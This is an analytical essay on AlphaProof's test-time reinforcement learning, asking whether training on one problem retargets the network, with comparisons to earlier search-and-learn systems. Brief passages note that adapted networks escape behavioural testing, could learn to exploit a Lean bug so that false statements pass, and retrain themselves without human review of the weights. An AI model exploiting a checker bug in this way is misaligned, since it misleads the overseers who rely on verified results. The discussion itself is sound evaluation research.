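An adapted network still needs a theorem statement, unlike the depot network in the delivery example, whose weights contain its destination. Even after days of training on P6, the network can't work on P6 until someone puts that statement at the root of the search. If the root contains P2 instead, the search looks for a proof of P2, perhaps badly. A proof of P6 would be useless there, because Lean checks every proof against the statement at the root.

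AlphaProof's network also uses the goal, as part of the proof state, to estimate how many steps remain, so a new theorem statement immediately produces new estimates. Stockfish's evaluation of chess positions, by contrast, is tuned to winning. Training on another problem may make AlphaProof's estimates less accurate, but they are still estimates for the new goal.

Test-time RL also uses the same kind of learning as main training. In main training, Hubert and colleagues gave tactic predictions a weight of 1.0 in the training objective and value estimates a weight of 0.001, so the network learned almost entirely by becoming more likely to write tactics that had worked. They list no different weights for test-time RL. People don't usually describe each of the million steps of main training as giving AlphaProof a new target, and test-time RL adds more steps of the same kind.

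The rule for success doesn't change either, since Lean accepts or rejects each proof. The rule varies more in TTT-Discover, the method from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that trains a language model on one scientific problem. Each problem description includes its own way of scoring a solution. A program for a graphics chip scores higher the faster it runs, while a method for cleaning up biological data scores higher the smaller its error.

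KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero does, is a useful precedent for test-time RL. In 2019 its developers trained it on the 120th problem of Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713. Players often call this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, the training started from KataGo's strongest network and took a week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the practice games started from the problem or from positions that arise in attempts to solve it, and the rest were ordinary games. These positions resemble the variants in test-time RL, although many came from human analysis.

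KataGo then suggested new moves in the main line of the problem. The best known human line had Black winning by three points, while KataGo's had White winning by one or two. Throughout the week it played to win, as before, except that the developers adjusted the point compensation so that winning required precise play. It would be odd to say that KataGo had acquired a new goal, since it had only become better at pursuing the same goal from one position.

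### The case that the target changes

KataGo's rule for winning stayed the same, but the positions on which training measured success did not. Test-time RL makes the same replacement. Leaving aside proof length and the details of the matchmaker, one can write the difference like this:

```text
R(S, p) = 1 if Lean accepts p as a proof of S, otherwise 0

main training:       J_main(θ) = average of R(S, p) over 80 million statements S
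test-time RL on P6:  J_P6(θ)   = average of R(S, p) over P6 and its variants
```

Here S is a theorem statement, p is what the search produces for it with weights θ, and J measures how good the weights are. Both kinds of training use the same R but different J, and training selects weights that do well on J. Weights that are good only at P6 get no special credit in main training but nearly full credit in test-time RL.

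In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, training on a new problem replaces the base objective. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the target problem is a parameter of the training process, and changing it makes training produce a different network. Both descriptions support the view that test-time RL retargets the training procedure.

The argument from the unchanged reward is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on how we write the reward. If S is an argument of R, a single reward covers every theorem. If we fix S as P6 and define R_P6(p) = R(P6, p), a proof of P2 can never earn that reward. Conversely, TTT-Discover's scoring rules can be rewritten as one function that takes the problem description as an argument. AlphaProof's checking procedure stays the same, but this doesn't show that training still has the same target.

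The adapted network also has a narrower purpose than the original. The TTT-Discover paper describes a model that "only needs to solve this single problem" and is a means to that end, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the trained model is the product. AlphaProof's adapted networks are also a means to an end, since the system returns to the main-training weights for the next hard problem.

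The reset might show that the developers expected test-time RL to make the network narrower, since DeepMind would have a reason to keep the trained weights if days of it made the network better at mathematics in general. But the reset could also have been meant to keep the results from depending on the order of the problems, as they would if each benchmark problem started from the weights left by the previous one.

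Test-time RL retargets the training procedure because it changes what training selects for, while the search still takes its target from the input. Whether it also retargets the network is less clear, because a new training objective J shows only which way training pushes the weights. The adapted network may lose most of its skill on other theorems or none of it.

### Training as an internal step

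The distinction hardly matters to someone who uses the whole system. The user supplies a theorem statement and waits for a proof, which may take minutes with fixed weights or days with test-time RL. On this view, the input retargets the whole system, and training is one of the things the system does before it returns a proof.

The developers' description fits this view. In their abstract, Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent and say that "it uses Test-Time RL" on the hardest problems, so training is part of what the agent does. Training is also a step within TTT-Discover's published algorithm, which takes a problem description and starting weights as inputs, updates the weights many times, and returns the best solution found but not the final weights.

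Rute's point that learning lets separate searches share their findings also supports this view. The run produces updated weights, but that isn't its purpose.

AlphaProof also routinely changes targets through its input when a contest problem asks for an answer. Each candidate answer from Gemini gives a separate theorem statement, so a single problem can supply a hundred or more. AlphaProof remains the same agent as it works through them, and it would be strange if it became a new one for the one statement that turned out to need more work.

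However, this view depends on what happens to the weights afterwards. KataGo's developers trained a network for a week on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 and published it so that Go players could analyse the problem with it, so it is natural to say that the training made a new player. If DeepMind saved the P6 network and sold it as a prover for similar problems, test-time RL on P6 would look like ordinary training. AlphaProof's test-time training therefore counts as an internal step partly because AlphaProof starts again from the main-training weights for each problem.

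The description of the whole system is accurate, but it gives little information about the network inside. It also fits the delivery firm's program, which takes an address and retrains its network overnight, even if that network works for only one depot. Determining whether AlphaProof is similar requires measuring how narrow its adapted network becomes.

### How far training could shift the odds

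Suppose, using invented numbers, that proving the target takes five particular tactics in a row, and the network from main training gives each one a probability of 0.05. A single attempt that writes one tactic per step succeeds with probability 0.05⁵, or about once in 3.2 million attempts. If test-time RL raises each probability to 0.30, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.30⁵, or about once in 410 attempts. Each step is six times likelier, so the whole proof is 6⁵ = 7,776 times likelier.

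The same weights produce the tactics for every theorem, so training on one may make the agent worse at another. Suppose a second problem also needs five tactics with a probability of 0.05 each, and training on the target lowers each probability to 0.02. The second problem's proof becomes about 98 times less likely (2.5⁵). The two proofs were equally likely before training, but afterwards the target's proof is about 760,000 times more likely than the other.

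AlphaProof samples six tactics at each new state, which changes the comparison. The last column gives the chance that the six samples include the right tactic at all five steps:

| Problem | Probability of each tactic | One attempt, one tactic per step | Six samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem before training | 0.05 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 770 |
| The target after training | 0.30 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 1.9 |
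| The other problem after training | 0.02 | 1 in 310 million | 1 in 52,000 |

With six samples, the search becomes about 410 times likelier to succeed on the target problem and about 67 times less likely to succeed on the other. The gain shrinks much more than the loss because a probability can't exceed 1, and six samples at 0.30 already include the right tactic 88% of the time. A search that takes many samples therefore gains less from specialisation than in the first calculation, while its loss on other problems is almost the same.

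The fall to 0.02 is only an assumption. If the second problem used similar tactics, training might instead raise their probabilities to 0.06, making a single attempt 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Even if the probabilities did fall, the search's target would still be a proof of the second problem, but the network would seldom propose the right steps.

### Swapping the problem

A simple experiment would test these assumptions. It would freeze the network after test-time RL on P6 and run its search on several hundred statements unrelated to P6. It would then run the main-training network on the same statements with the same budget and compare the number of proofs.

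Testing both networks on 400 statements, with 2 TPU-minutes per statement for each network, would use about 27 TPU-hours, or roughly $58 at the 2026 price that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported. Adapting the network beforehand takes 1,200 TPU-hours at the smaller budget. The main-training network proves about 45% of the Olympiad algebra problems with 2 TPU-minutes each. If the 400 statements were of that difficulty, the standard error of the difference between the networks would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the test would reliably detect a drop of seven points or more. Comparing the networks statement by statement could detect smaller drops.

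A single average could hide important differences, so the test statements should vary in their distance from the target. Variants that the network never practised on would show how far the new skill reaches. Other problems in the same subject would show whether it helps or hurts on related problems, and problems from other subjects would show what the network has forgotten. The experiment also needs several adapted networks, because a week of training on inequalities may do different damage from a week on problems about snails on boards.

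Lower scores on unrelated statements would show a loss of skill. To find out whether the weights store something closer to a target, the experimenters could use statements that closely resemble the old one but need a different proof. In P1, for example, the sum rounds each term down, and the proof for α between 0 and 1 takes n to be 1/α rounded up. If each term were rounded up instead, the even integers would still be the only answer, but the old choice of n would fail whenever 1/α is a whole number. For α = 1/2, it gives n = 2, and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which is a multiple of 2. Choosing n = 3 works because the sum is 4, which is not a multiple of 3.

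If the network kept writing the old n when given a new statement, and the search got stuck as a result, it would be following a memorised route instead of responding to the statement. That would be the clearest sign that training had moved part of the target problem from the input into the weights. The old problem still would not be a full target, because the old tactics would be wrong for the new theorem and Lean would never accept them as a proof.

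Nobody seems to have published this experiment for AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues report test-time RL solve rates only for the problem on which each run trained. Outsiders can't run the experiment without the weights. The settings that limit forgetting, such as the 25% share of older examples, suggest that the developers saw it as a risk, but they don't show how much forgetting remains.

### The nearest published experiments

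*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on robots. The robots' control policies adapted to increasingly severe disturbances during use. The researchers then froze the adapted policies and returned the robots to flat ground without disturbances. Under both adaptation methods, performance immediately matched that of a policy that had never adapted. The result is encouraging, but the experiment changed the conditions and kept the task the same. AlphaProof adapts to a new problem, and the swap would change the problem again.

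The Go networks are closer to AlphaProof in method, but the evidence from them is only the developers' expectations. In the release note for KataGo's one-problem network, the *Igo Hatsuyoron 120 Special Net*, the developer expected it to play ordinary games at a superhuman level. He thought it was probably weaker than the standard network, but he hadn't tested this and wouldn't have been entirely surprised if it were stronger.

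Another KataGo network trained for a few months only on positions from the 9×9 board. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says this network "will have forgotten" how to evaluate other board sizes accurately. The one-problem network kept 30% ordinary games, while the 9×9 network kept no other boards, which suggests that the share of ordinary material matters a lot. AlphaProof's 25% is close to that 30%. However, KataGo's ordinary games were new games played by the current network, so they also trained it to keep winning from ordinary positions. AlphaProof's older examples come from Mathlib and from the main-training model.

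Training on one problem can also improve performance on others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small language model for mathematics on a single problem. Its score on the standard MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about as much as after training on 1,209 problems that included the same one. The score improved in every branch of mathematics in the benchmark, not only the one the training problem came from.

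Training on a single problem did not make the model narrow, but this is probably weak evidence about AlphaProof. The best training problems were easy ones that the model could already nearly solve, and with some of them much of the gain seems to have come from learning to write answers in the expected format. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4%, so the model apparently had ability that it wasn't using. AlphaProof has already had a million steps of main training to bring out such ability, so practice on P6 has less to add on other problems.

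Wang and colleagues also found that specialisation can damage a model's reasoning on the one problem it trains on. After more than a thousand training steps, that reasoning turned into long gibberish in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. The model's answers to the benchmark problems stayed readable and accurate, so a swap test that used only unrelated problems would have missed the change.

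Training on one subject has caused large losses in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one model's average programming score from 67.46 to 29.59, while its average on logic puzzles rose from 9.07 to 21.13. A swap test for AlphaProof should therefore report each subject separately, because an average over algebra, analysis and combinatorics could stay unchanged despite a large loss in one of them.

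*RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples. The researchers trained dozens of models and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task. Under both methods, the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original, predicted forgetting.

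It isn't obvious which side AlphaProof falls on. It learns from state-tactic pairs, as in supervised fine-tuning, but its own searches produce most of them. The finding still suggests a quicker check than a full swap test. DeepMind could give both networks the same few thousand ordinary proof states and compare the probabilities they assign to tactics. If the probabilities barely differed, large losses would be unlikely, and no proof search would be necessary.

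Test-time RL can make a model forget by training it on wrong answers. One method for language models has no checker, so it trains on the model's most common answer to each problem as if it were correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the problems whose most common answer was right before training. After training, one small model solved only about 90% of them, while another solved nearly all. The paper attributes the losses to systematic errors in the answers used for training. AlphaProof never trains on a proof that Lean has rejected, so it can't lose skill this way, although it can still lose skill by neglecting other kinds of theorem.

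These experiments suggest a moderate loss for AlphaProof that varies widely between subjects. Complete forgetting seems unlikely because a quarter of the examples come from older material, and general improvement seems unlikely because the main training was so extensive. The evidence for both judgements is indirect, and a run of 2.5 million steps, if any went that far, would be much longer than any of the language model experiments.

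### Changing the target and testing the network

Wentworth's method requires researchers to find a search process inside a trained network. This step is trivial for AlphaProof, because its developers wrote the search and gave it an explicit place for the target. The fact that AlphaProof is easy to retarget is therefore almost no evidence that the method would work on a system that learned its search and goals through training. AlphaProof does still face one difficulty Wentworth raises, which is that someone has to choose the right target. A faulty Lean translation, for example, gives it the wrong one.

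Replacing the target problem partway through test-time RL redirects only the search at first. Suppose someone replaces P6 with P2 after two days. The next search starts from P2, but the variants still concern P6, the store is full of proof states from those variants, and the network has spent two days learning to finish them. To change the target completely, the user would have to restart from the main-training weights with new variants, or let the loop run until the old material no longer had an effect.

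The weights also matter for measuring what AlphaProof can do. Tests of the main-training network, before test-time RL, can understate the adapted network's ability on its target problem, since test-time RL solves many problems that the original network fails to solve. If the adapted network has forgotten other material, these tests overstate its ability on other problems.

Behavioural tests of the original network also wouldn't cover the adapted networks. Suppose evaluators ran a thousand searches with the original network and never saw it exploit a bug in Lean to make the checker accept a false statement. Test-time RL reinforces whatever Lean accepts, so if one search on a false variant found such a bug, further training would make the network more likely to use it.

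Testing every adapted network would be impractical, because each hard problem produces a new one and the network changes throughout the run. Evaluators could instead run the whole loop on a sample of target problems and examine the resulting networks. AlphaProof has only a modest need for this testing, because a poorly adapted network mostly wastes computing time and Lean still checks its proofs. A robot that keeps training while it works has no equivalent checker, and its mistakes take effect before anyone can test the new weights.

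## Is learning during a problem a form of search or a form of training?

Long before AlphaProof, researchers built programs that learned while working on a problem. Some researchers called this search, others called it training, and one team used both names for the same procedure.

### A Go program with two memories

Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, described Dyna-2, a design for programs that learn both before a game and during it. David Silver later gave the 2024 talk on AlphaProof. Their Go program judged each move by adding two estimates:

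```text
value of a move = φ · θ_permanent + φ · θ_temporary
```

Here φ records which patterns of stones are on the board after the move, and each θ gives every pattern a weight. The patterns cover at most 3×3 points. A 9×9 board has nearly a million of them, with about 200 present at any time. The permanent weights came from 100,000 games of self-play. The temporary weights start at zero in every game. Before each move, the program simulates games from the current position and adjusts the temporary weights to fit how those games go.

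For example, Go players usually avoid the "empty triangle", three stones in an L shape with the fourth point of the square empty. The permanent weights can learn that general rule. In some positions the shape is good, and the temporary weights can learn this for the current game without changing the general rule.

With only the permanent weights, the program won 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard test opponent. Compared with UCT, the leading tree search of the time, it did slightly better with only the temporary weights and much better with both.

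Silver and colleagues also showed that ordinary tree search is a special case of their method. A tree search keeps an average result for each move at each position and updates it after every simulated game:

```text
new average = old average + (result − old average) / n
```

If a move has won two of four games and then wins a fifth, its average rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.50/5 = 0.60. This update is a learning rule with a step size of 1/n, where n is the number of games played. Dyna-2 becomes tree search when its permanent weights are removed and each combination of position and move has its own weight. Conversely, Silver and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on simulated games, with a temporary memory, "becomes a high performance search algorithm".

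On this account, AlphaProof already learns during an ordinary search with fixed weights, because it keeps running averages in its search tree. But each average applies only to one tactic at one proof state. Test-time RL updates the proof network's weights, so what it learns carries over to similar states.

### Adjusting a network to one map

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that reads the coordinates of the cities and assigns probabilities to possible tours. They used two objectives:

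```text
one map s:   J(θ | s) = average length of the tours that weights θ produce on s
many maps:   J(θ)     = average of J(θ | s) over the training maps
```

Ordinary training lowers J(θ), the expected tour length across many maps. Active search lowers J(θ | s), the expected tour length for the single map s that the user wants solved. It samples 128 tours, shifts probability from the longer ones to the shorter ones, repeats this up to 10,000 times, and returns the shortest tour it found. It starts again from the pretrained weights for each new map, as AlphaProof does for each hard problem.

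Bello and colleagues also ran the comparison that is missing for AlphaProof. They gave a network with fixed weights the same number of samples, 1.28 million per map. These are their results for maps with 100 cities:

| Method | Average tour length | Time per map |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, one tour | 8.30 | 0.01 seconds |
| Pretrained network, 1.28 million tours, fixed weights | 7.88 | 44 minutes |
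| Active search from the pretrained network | 7.83 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Active search from random weights | 8.19 | 25 hours |
| Shortest possible | 7.77 | |

Learning removed almost half of the remaining excess length. It also did better in equal time, with active search reaching a tour length of 7.87 after 20 minutes. On maps with 50 cities, however, it only matched sampling with fixed weights and took almost five times as long. Bello and colleagues found that it sometimes led to worse tours when the space of solutions was small. If the same holds for proofs, it makes sense to reserve test-time RL for hard problems.

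Active search is easier than test-time RL in one respect. Every tour has a length, so the network gets useful feedback from its first attempt. Lean gives no partial credit for a failed proof, which is why AlphaProof needs variants.

*RL4CO* (2023), a benchmark for networks that solve such optimisation problems, calls this kind of method "transductive RL", meaning reinforcement learning on the very cases the system has to solve. Active search was slow because it adjusted all the weights for each map. The methods in *Efficient Active Search for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2021) adjust only some of them. These methods beat a well-known hand-built solver on a vehicle routing problem, and they let networks solve problems much larger than any they were trained on.

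### Replacing the search tree

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, first trained a network for the game as a whole, which they called the blueprint. When a player has to move, their program does the following:

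1. It starts from the blueprint's weights and simulates the next three moves many times, guessing the hidden cards from what the player knows.
2. It trains the network for 5,000 steps on these simulations, mixed with some examples from the blueprint's own training to keep the learning stable.
3. It compares the new network with the blueprint on 10,000 simulated games.
4. If the new network scores at least 0.05 points more on average, the player follows it for three moves. Otherwise the player makes the blueprint's move.
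5. At the next search, it starts from the blueprint again.

Fickinger and colleagues used the names "RL Fine-Tuning" and "RL Search" interchangeably for this.

They gave up the tree because of its size. An older method that looked one move ahead had about 20 options to compare, but if two players plan their moves together, there are about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, joint plans. Many situations in the tree are nearly alike, and a network can learn about them together.

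Fine-tuning was slower, taking 69 seconds per move on more hardware, while the older method took four. But fine-tuning could also look three moves ahead, which the older method couldn't do at all, and this took only 88 seconds. In ordinary Hanabi, the blueprint was already so strong that the gains were hard to detect. In a harder version with two hint tokens instead of eight, fine-tuning clearly did better, especially when it planned for both players.

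AlphaProof trains its network at test time and also keeps tree search. Rute argues for learning on the grounds that separate branches can't share what they find. Fickinger and colleagues dropped tree search for the same reason.

### Provers that practised on the test

Learning during the attempt also has a history in theorem proving. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) had a prover work through 2,003 problems repeatedly, learning from its attempts after each round. It proved 770 problems without learning and 1,235 in the twentieth round.

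Each round allowed 200,000 inference steps per problem, or four million over the twenty rounds. A similar prover that didn't learn proved 1,034 problems when allowed four million steps on each. The learning prover did better with about the same number of steps, although each of its steps took about four times as long.

Lample and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale with HyperTree Proof Search, Meta's prover. In what they called a transductive setup, the prover trains on a set of theorems without their proofs and is scored on how many of them it proves. One of their measures counts a theorem as solved if the prover proved it at least once during training.

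They then checked whether the improvement came only from the large number of attempts. On theorems in Metamath, another formal proof language, a network with fixed weights levelled off at 66%, while one that kept learning passed 74% with the same number of attempts. In a simpler environment they built for proving identities, the learning prover reached 91.3% and a network with fixed weights never exceeded 36%. This is better evidence for the value of learning than anything published about AlphaProof, though matching the number of attempts doesn't account for the computation used in training.

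In August 2024, Rute raised the same issue on the Lean forum about DeepSeek-Prover, a Lean prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers had translated a large number of competition problems into Lean for training, and Rute wasn't sure they had left out the problems in MiniF2F, the benchmark they used to test it. If they hadn't, the prover had tried the test problems many times during training, and its score partly measured what he called "reinforcement learning inference". He added that this might be too cynical and that somebody would have to look into the details.

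*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reused the first version's theorems for training, so any overlap with benchmark problems would have carried over. The proofs would still be correct, because Lean checked them. But the benchmark score would be a misleading forecast of performance on new problems, and the computation used on the overlapping problems during training would count toward the total needed to solve them. AlphaProof's results with test-time RL avoid both issues because DeepMind states that the system trains on each target and reports the computation budget.

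### Solving one case or learning to answer many

Beren Millidge offers a way to sort these methods in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay on AI safety. Direct optimisation works out an answer to the problem at hand. Amortised optimisation learns a function from many problems and their solutions, and then applies that function to new ones. The name comes from accounting, since the cost of learning is spread over every later use. In simplified form:

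```text
direct:      answer(x) = the candidate y with the lowest loss(y, x)

amortised:   φ*        = the weights φ with the lowest average loss(f_φ(x), x)
                         over a collection of problems x
             answer(x) = f_φ*(x)
```

Tree search is Millidge's standard example of direct optimisation. A network that outputs an answer in one pass performs amortised optimisation. He describes AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a hybrid because a learned network guides its tree search. AlphaProof with fixed weights is the same kind of hybrid.

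Main training is amortised. By Kripner and Straka's figures, it took 80,000 TPU-days for 80 million statements, or about 86 TPU-seconds each, and the resulting network helps with every later problem. Test-time RL applies the same kind of learning to a single problem, using 50 or 500 TPU-days.

The two formulas also coincide when the collection contains only one problem. The average then disappears, and amortised optimisation becomes a search for the weights that give the best answer to that problem, which is what active search does. Test-time RL is similar, but its collection contains the target and a large number of variants. Within a run, the network applies what it learns across many proof states, though the whole run is aimed at one theorem.

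The distinction matters to Millidge because he expects the two kinds of system to carry different risks. A direct optimiser with enough computation can do things unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised one mostly stays close to its data, so its behaviour is easier to predict before it is used. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning can use extra computation to collect more experience. The data would then include whatever a direct optimiser would have found, and checking the data could be as hard as checking the search.

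The objection seems right for test-time RL. Its training data comes from AlphaProof's own searches, and most of that data doesn't exist until someone supplies the target problem, so nobody could have inspected it in advance.

Millidge also observes that people act on habit in familiar tasks and plan deliberately when a task is new and hard, whereas AI systems usually combine habit and planning in one fixed way. AlphaProof has a crude version of this human flexibility, since it uses test-time RL only on hard problems.

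### When do mistakes count?

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* draws a different distinction. He wrote it in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimiser seemed to him to cover only half the subject. A selection process can try many options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final output. An algorithm that tests thousands of settings for a machine and reports the best is one example. A control process gets only one path through the world, and every decision along it counts. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile.

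The two often occur together. A chess program controls a real game, where it can't take back a move, and it chooses each move by selection among simulated ones. The Go and Hanabi programs above work the same way, and they learn during the simulation.

Lean lets AlphaProof abandon a failed line of proof and start again, so a bad tactic does no lasting harm, unlike a bad move in a real game. Its tree search therefore selects among proofs. Main training selects among weights, and test-time RL selects weights in order to select a proof.

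| Process in AlphaProof | Direct or amortised? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with fixed weights | Direct, guided by an amortised network | Selection among proofs |
| Main training | Amortised over 80 million statements | Selection among weights |
| Test-time RL | Amortised over the variants, for the sake of one theorem | Selection among weights, to find one proof |

Demski's distinction explains why AlphaProof can train while it works, although it doesn't separate search from training. Demski says few people would run gradient descent on a network that is serving users, because performance can drop sharply before it recovers. In AlphaProof, a drop like that only wastes computation.

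AlphaProof has one element of control. Demski points out that a good search also has to decide what to try next, and can't recover the computation it uses on a bad choice. The matchmaker makes such decisions, and doubling the search budgets is a way to make them without wasting much computation.

Demski was not satisfied with his own definitions of selection and control. The best distinction he found was that only the end result matters in selection, while each outcome along the way matters in control. But evolution is surely selection, and it looks more like a process in which each outcome matters. He ended by suggesting that "selection" and "control" may describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

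### Four places to draw the line

Neither distinction gives a simple test for whether a given run is search or training. Four simpler criteria might:

| Criterion | Sign of search | Sign of training | AlphaProof's test-time RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the changes last? | The system discards them | The system keeps them | Search: the next hard problem starts from the main-training weights |
| Who starts it? | The system | People | Unclear |
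| How long does a new target take? | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks | Training: up to three days at the Olympiad |
| Do the changes help on other problems? | No | Yes | Unknown |

Whether the learned weights are kept from one problem to the next matches how researchers have used the words "search" and "training". The temporary weights in the Go program last for one game, the Hanabi network lasts for three moves, and active search starts afresh with each map. Kaliszyk's and Lample's teams kept their weights between problems and spoke of learning and training. By this criterion, AlphaProof's test-time RL is search, because it doesn't carry the weights learned on one problem over to the next.

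However, a system can keep the results of a search without any training. The agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues stores the proofs that AlphaProof finds in a shared cache, which is not a trained model. Whether learning during a problem counts as search or training can also change afterwards if developers decide to keep the weights, as KataGo's developers did with the network they trained on one problem.

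It is unclear who starts the process in AlphaProof. Chen and Jiang describe test-time RL as the next step when a short search fails, and a program could easily apply that rule. But DeepMind's team chose the budgets of 50 and 500 TPU-days when they measured the solve rates, and at the Olympiad a person may have decided when to begin. Who starts the process is also a poor criterion in general, because the delivery firm's program starts its own retraining every night and that is still training.

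Who starts the process matters for oversight, because when a system retrains itself, nobody looks at the new weights before they are used. Fickinger's program automatically checked each new network and used it only if it beat the blueprint by a set margin. AlphaProof instead relies on Lean to check the proofs.

Switching time mostly reflects the size of the job, so it shows how hard a system is to redirect but not whether the system is searching or training. Judged by switching time, AlphaProof is training, the opposite of the conclusion from persistence, because a new hard problem can take it days. But earlier programs that also changed their weights for the case in front of them took very different amounts of time. The Go program simulated almost 2,000 games per second, so it could relearn its temporary weights from 1,000 games in about half a second. Fine-tuning for Hanabi took one to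 three minutes per move, and active search took over three hours per map. AlphaProof can also search for 12 TPU-hours without changing any weights.

The most informative of the four criteria is whether the changes help on other problems, because it concerns what the weights have learned. The Metamath results of Lample and colleagues show how to measure this. With eight attempts per theorem, online training raised their prover's success rate from 61.0% to 81.0% on the theorems used in training, and from 55.8% to 65.6% on theorems it had never seen. Roughly half of the gain carried over, so that run was both an attempt on particular theorems and general training.

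Lample's prover practised on thousands of different theorems, though, while AlphaProof practises on one theorem and its variants, so AlphaProof's gain on other problems is probably much smaller and could be negative. The Go program's temporary weights would be harmful in most other games, because a program that had learned to play the empty triangle would keep playing it in positions where it loses. Only the swap test described earlier would show whether AlphaProof's adapted networks also do worse on other problems.

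## Do other AI systems need to train on each new problem?

Since 2025, several other AI systems have changed their weights while working on a problem. They differ from AlphaProof mainly in what they practise on and how they find out whether an attempt succeeded. Over the same period, language models with fixed weights have solved Olympiad problems and some open research problems.

### Learning from the most common answer

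In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method mentioned earlier, which trains a language model on its own most common answers when no checker is available. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, but the method has little in common with AlphaProof's test-time RL.

The model answers each question in a benchmark 64 times. A program gives a reward of 1 to each response that reached the most common final answer and 0 to the rest, then trains the model on 32 of the responses. The program repeats this over the whole benchmark, up to 80 times for the smallest benchmark. The training does not use the true answers.

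One mathematical model with seven billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American school contest, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. The trained models could also score higher than the original model did by majority vote. As a model improves, its votes become more accurate, so it can learn more from them in later rounds.

The method depends on the most common answer usually being right. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer earns rewards, becomes more common and then wins later votes more easily. The paper proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which brings the method closer to AlphaProof's use of Lean.

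*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes of a wrong majority vote: sampling too few responses and a model that favors the wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote about 41% of the time with five responses, but only about a fifth of the time with 64. More responses would reduce this error further. If the model instead gave the wrong answer 55% of the time, more responses would make the wrong answer win more often.

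Results for weak models are uneven, because a model that almost never finds the right answer will rarely have it as its most common answer. Two of the models Zuo and colleagues tested started at 0.8% on AIME. After training, one scored 3.3% and the other scored zero.

Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark and then tested a trained model on the other benchmarks, where its scores also rose. The method therefore looks more like a second round of general training than like work on particular questions. Some of the gain may come from ability the model already had but wasn't using, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with training a model on a single problem.

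### Easier integrals and useful lemmas

LADDER is closer to AlphaProof because it practises on variants. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a language model generate easier versions of a problem, then easier versions of those, and learn by solving them. They tested it on integrals, which suit this training because a computer can check an answer by differentiating it. For example, someone who can't integrate x²eˣ might first integrate eˣ, then xeˣ, and use that result to solve the original.

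A model with three billion weights improved from 1% to 82% on undergraduate integrals. A model with seven billion weights scored 73% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. When Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained it on variants of the exam problems, its score rose to 90%. This extra training removed about 63% of the remaining errors, a larger share than AlphaProof's test-time RL removed in most subjects. Integrals are an easier case, though, because solving a simpler integral is often a step in solving a harder one.

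Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover of the same name that also trains at test time. Aristotle searches through tactics as AlphaProof does, but its network has more than 200 billion weights, and a second component writes a proof of the target theorem in ordinary language, breaks it into short lemmas and translates them into Lean. The search then tries to prove the lemmas and the target. If the target remains unproved, Aristotle retrains the network on records of these searches and tries again.

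In Aristotle, a proved lemma can become part of the final proof, unlike a variant in AlphaProof. What the network learns by training on a lemma from one plan can also help it prove lemmas in another.

Before the 2025 Olympiad, Harmonic found that the retrained network solved hard problems that the original network had failed to solve with the same amount of search. The company gives no figures for this gain, and the comparison doesn't count the compute used for retraining. Harmonic also doesn't say whether it keeps the new weights for later problems, but it describes the training as improving "specialization" on a given problem, which suggests that the weights are meant only for that problem.

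Harmonic also says that this training is invaluable when a problem uses unfamiliar definitions, because the network can learn from its early attempts to handle them. This seems to conflict with AlphaProof's results in combinatorics, where unfamiliar definitions are common and test-time RL added few proofs. Aristotle's larger network or its lemmas might account for the difference. At the 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle proved a result about winning strategies in a two-player game, which required the same kind of definition as the snail problem that AlphaProof failed to solve. However, Harmonic didn't publish a run of the game problem without retraining.

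### Training for a single good solution

TTT-Discover works on problems where a program can score every attempt, so it doesn't need variants or lemmas. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a run trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps, with 512 attempted solutions in each. Training changes only a small set of added weights, which makes a run relatively cheap, at around $500.

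The training objective differs from the usual one because a single excellent solution matters more than a good average:

```text
ordinary objective:      average of R
TTT-Discover objective:  log( average of e^(β·R) )
```

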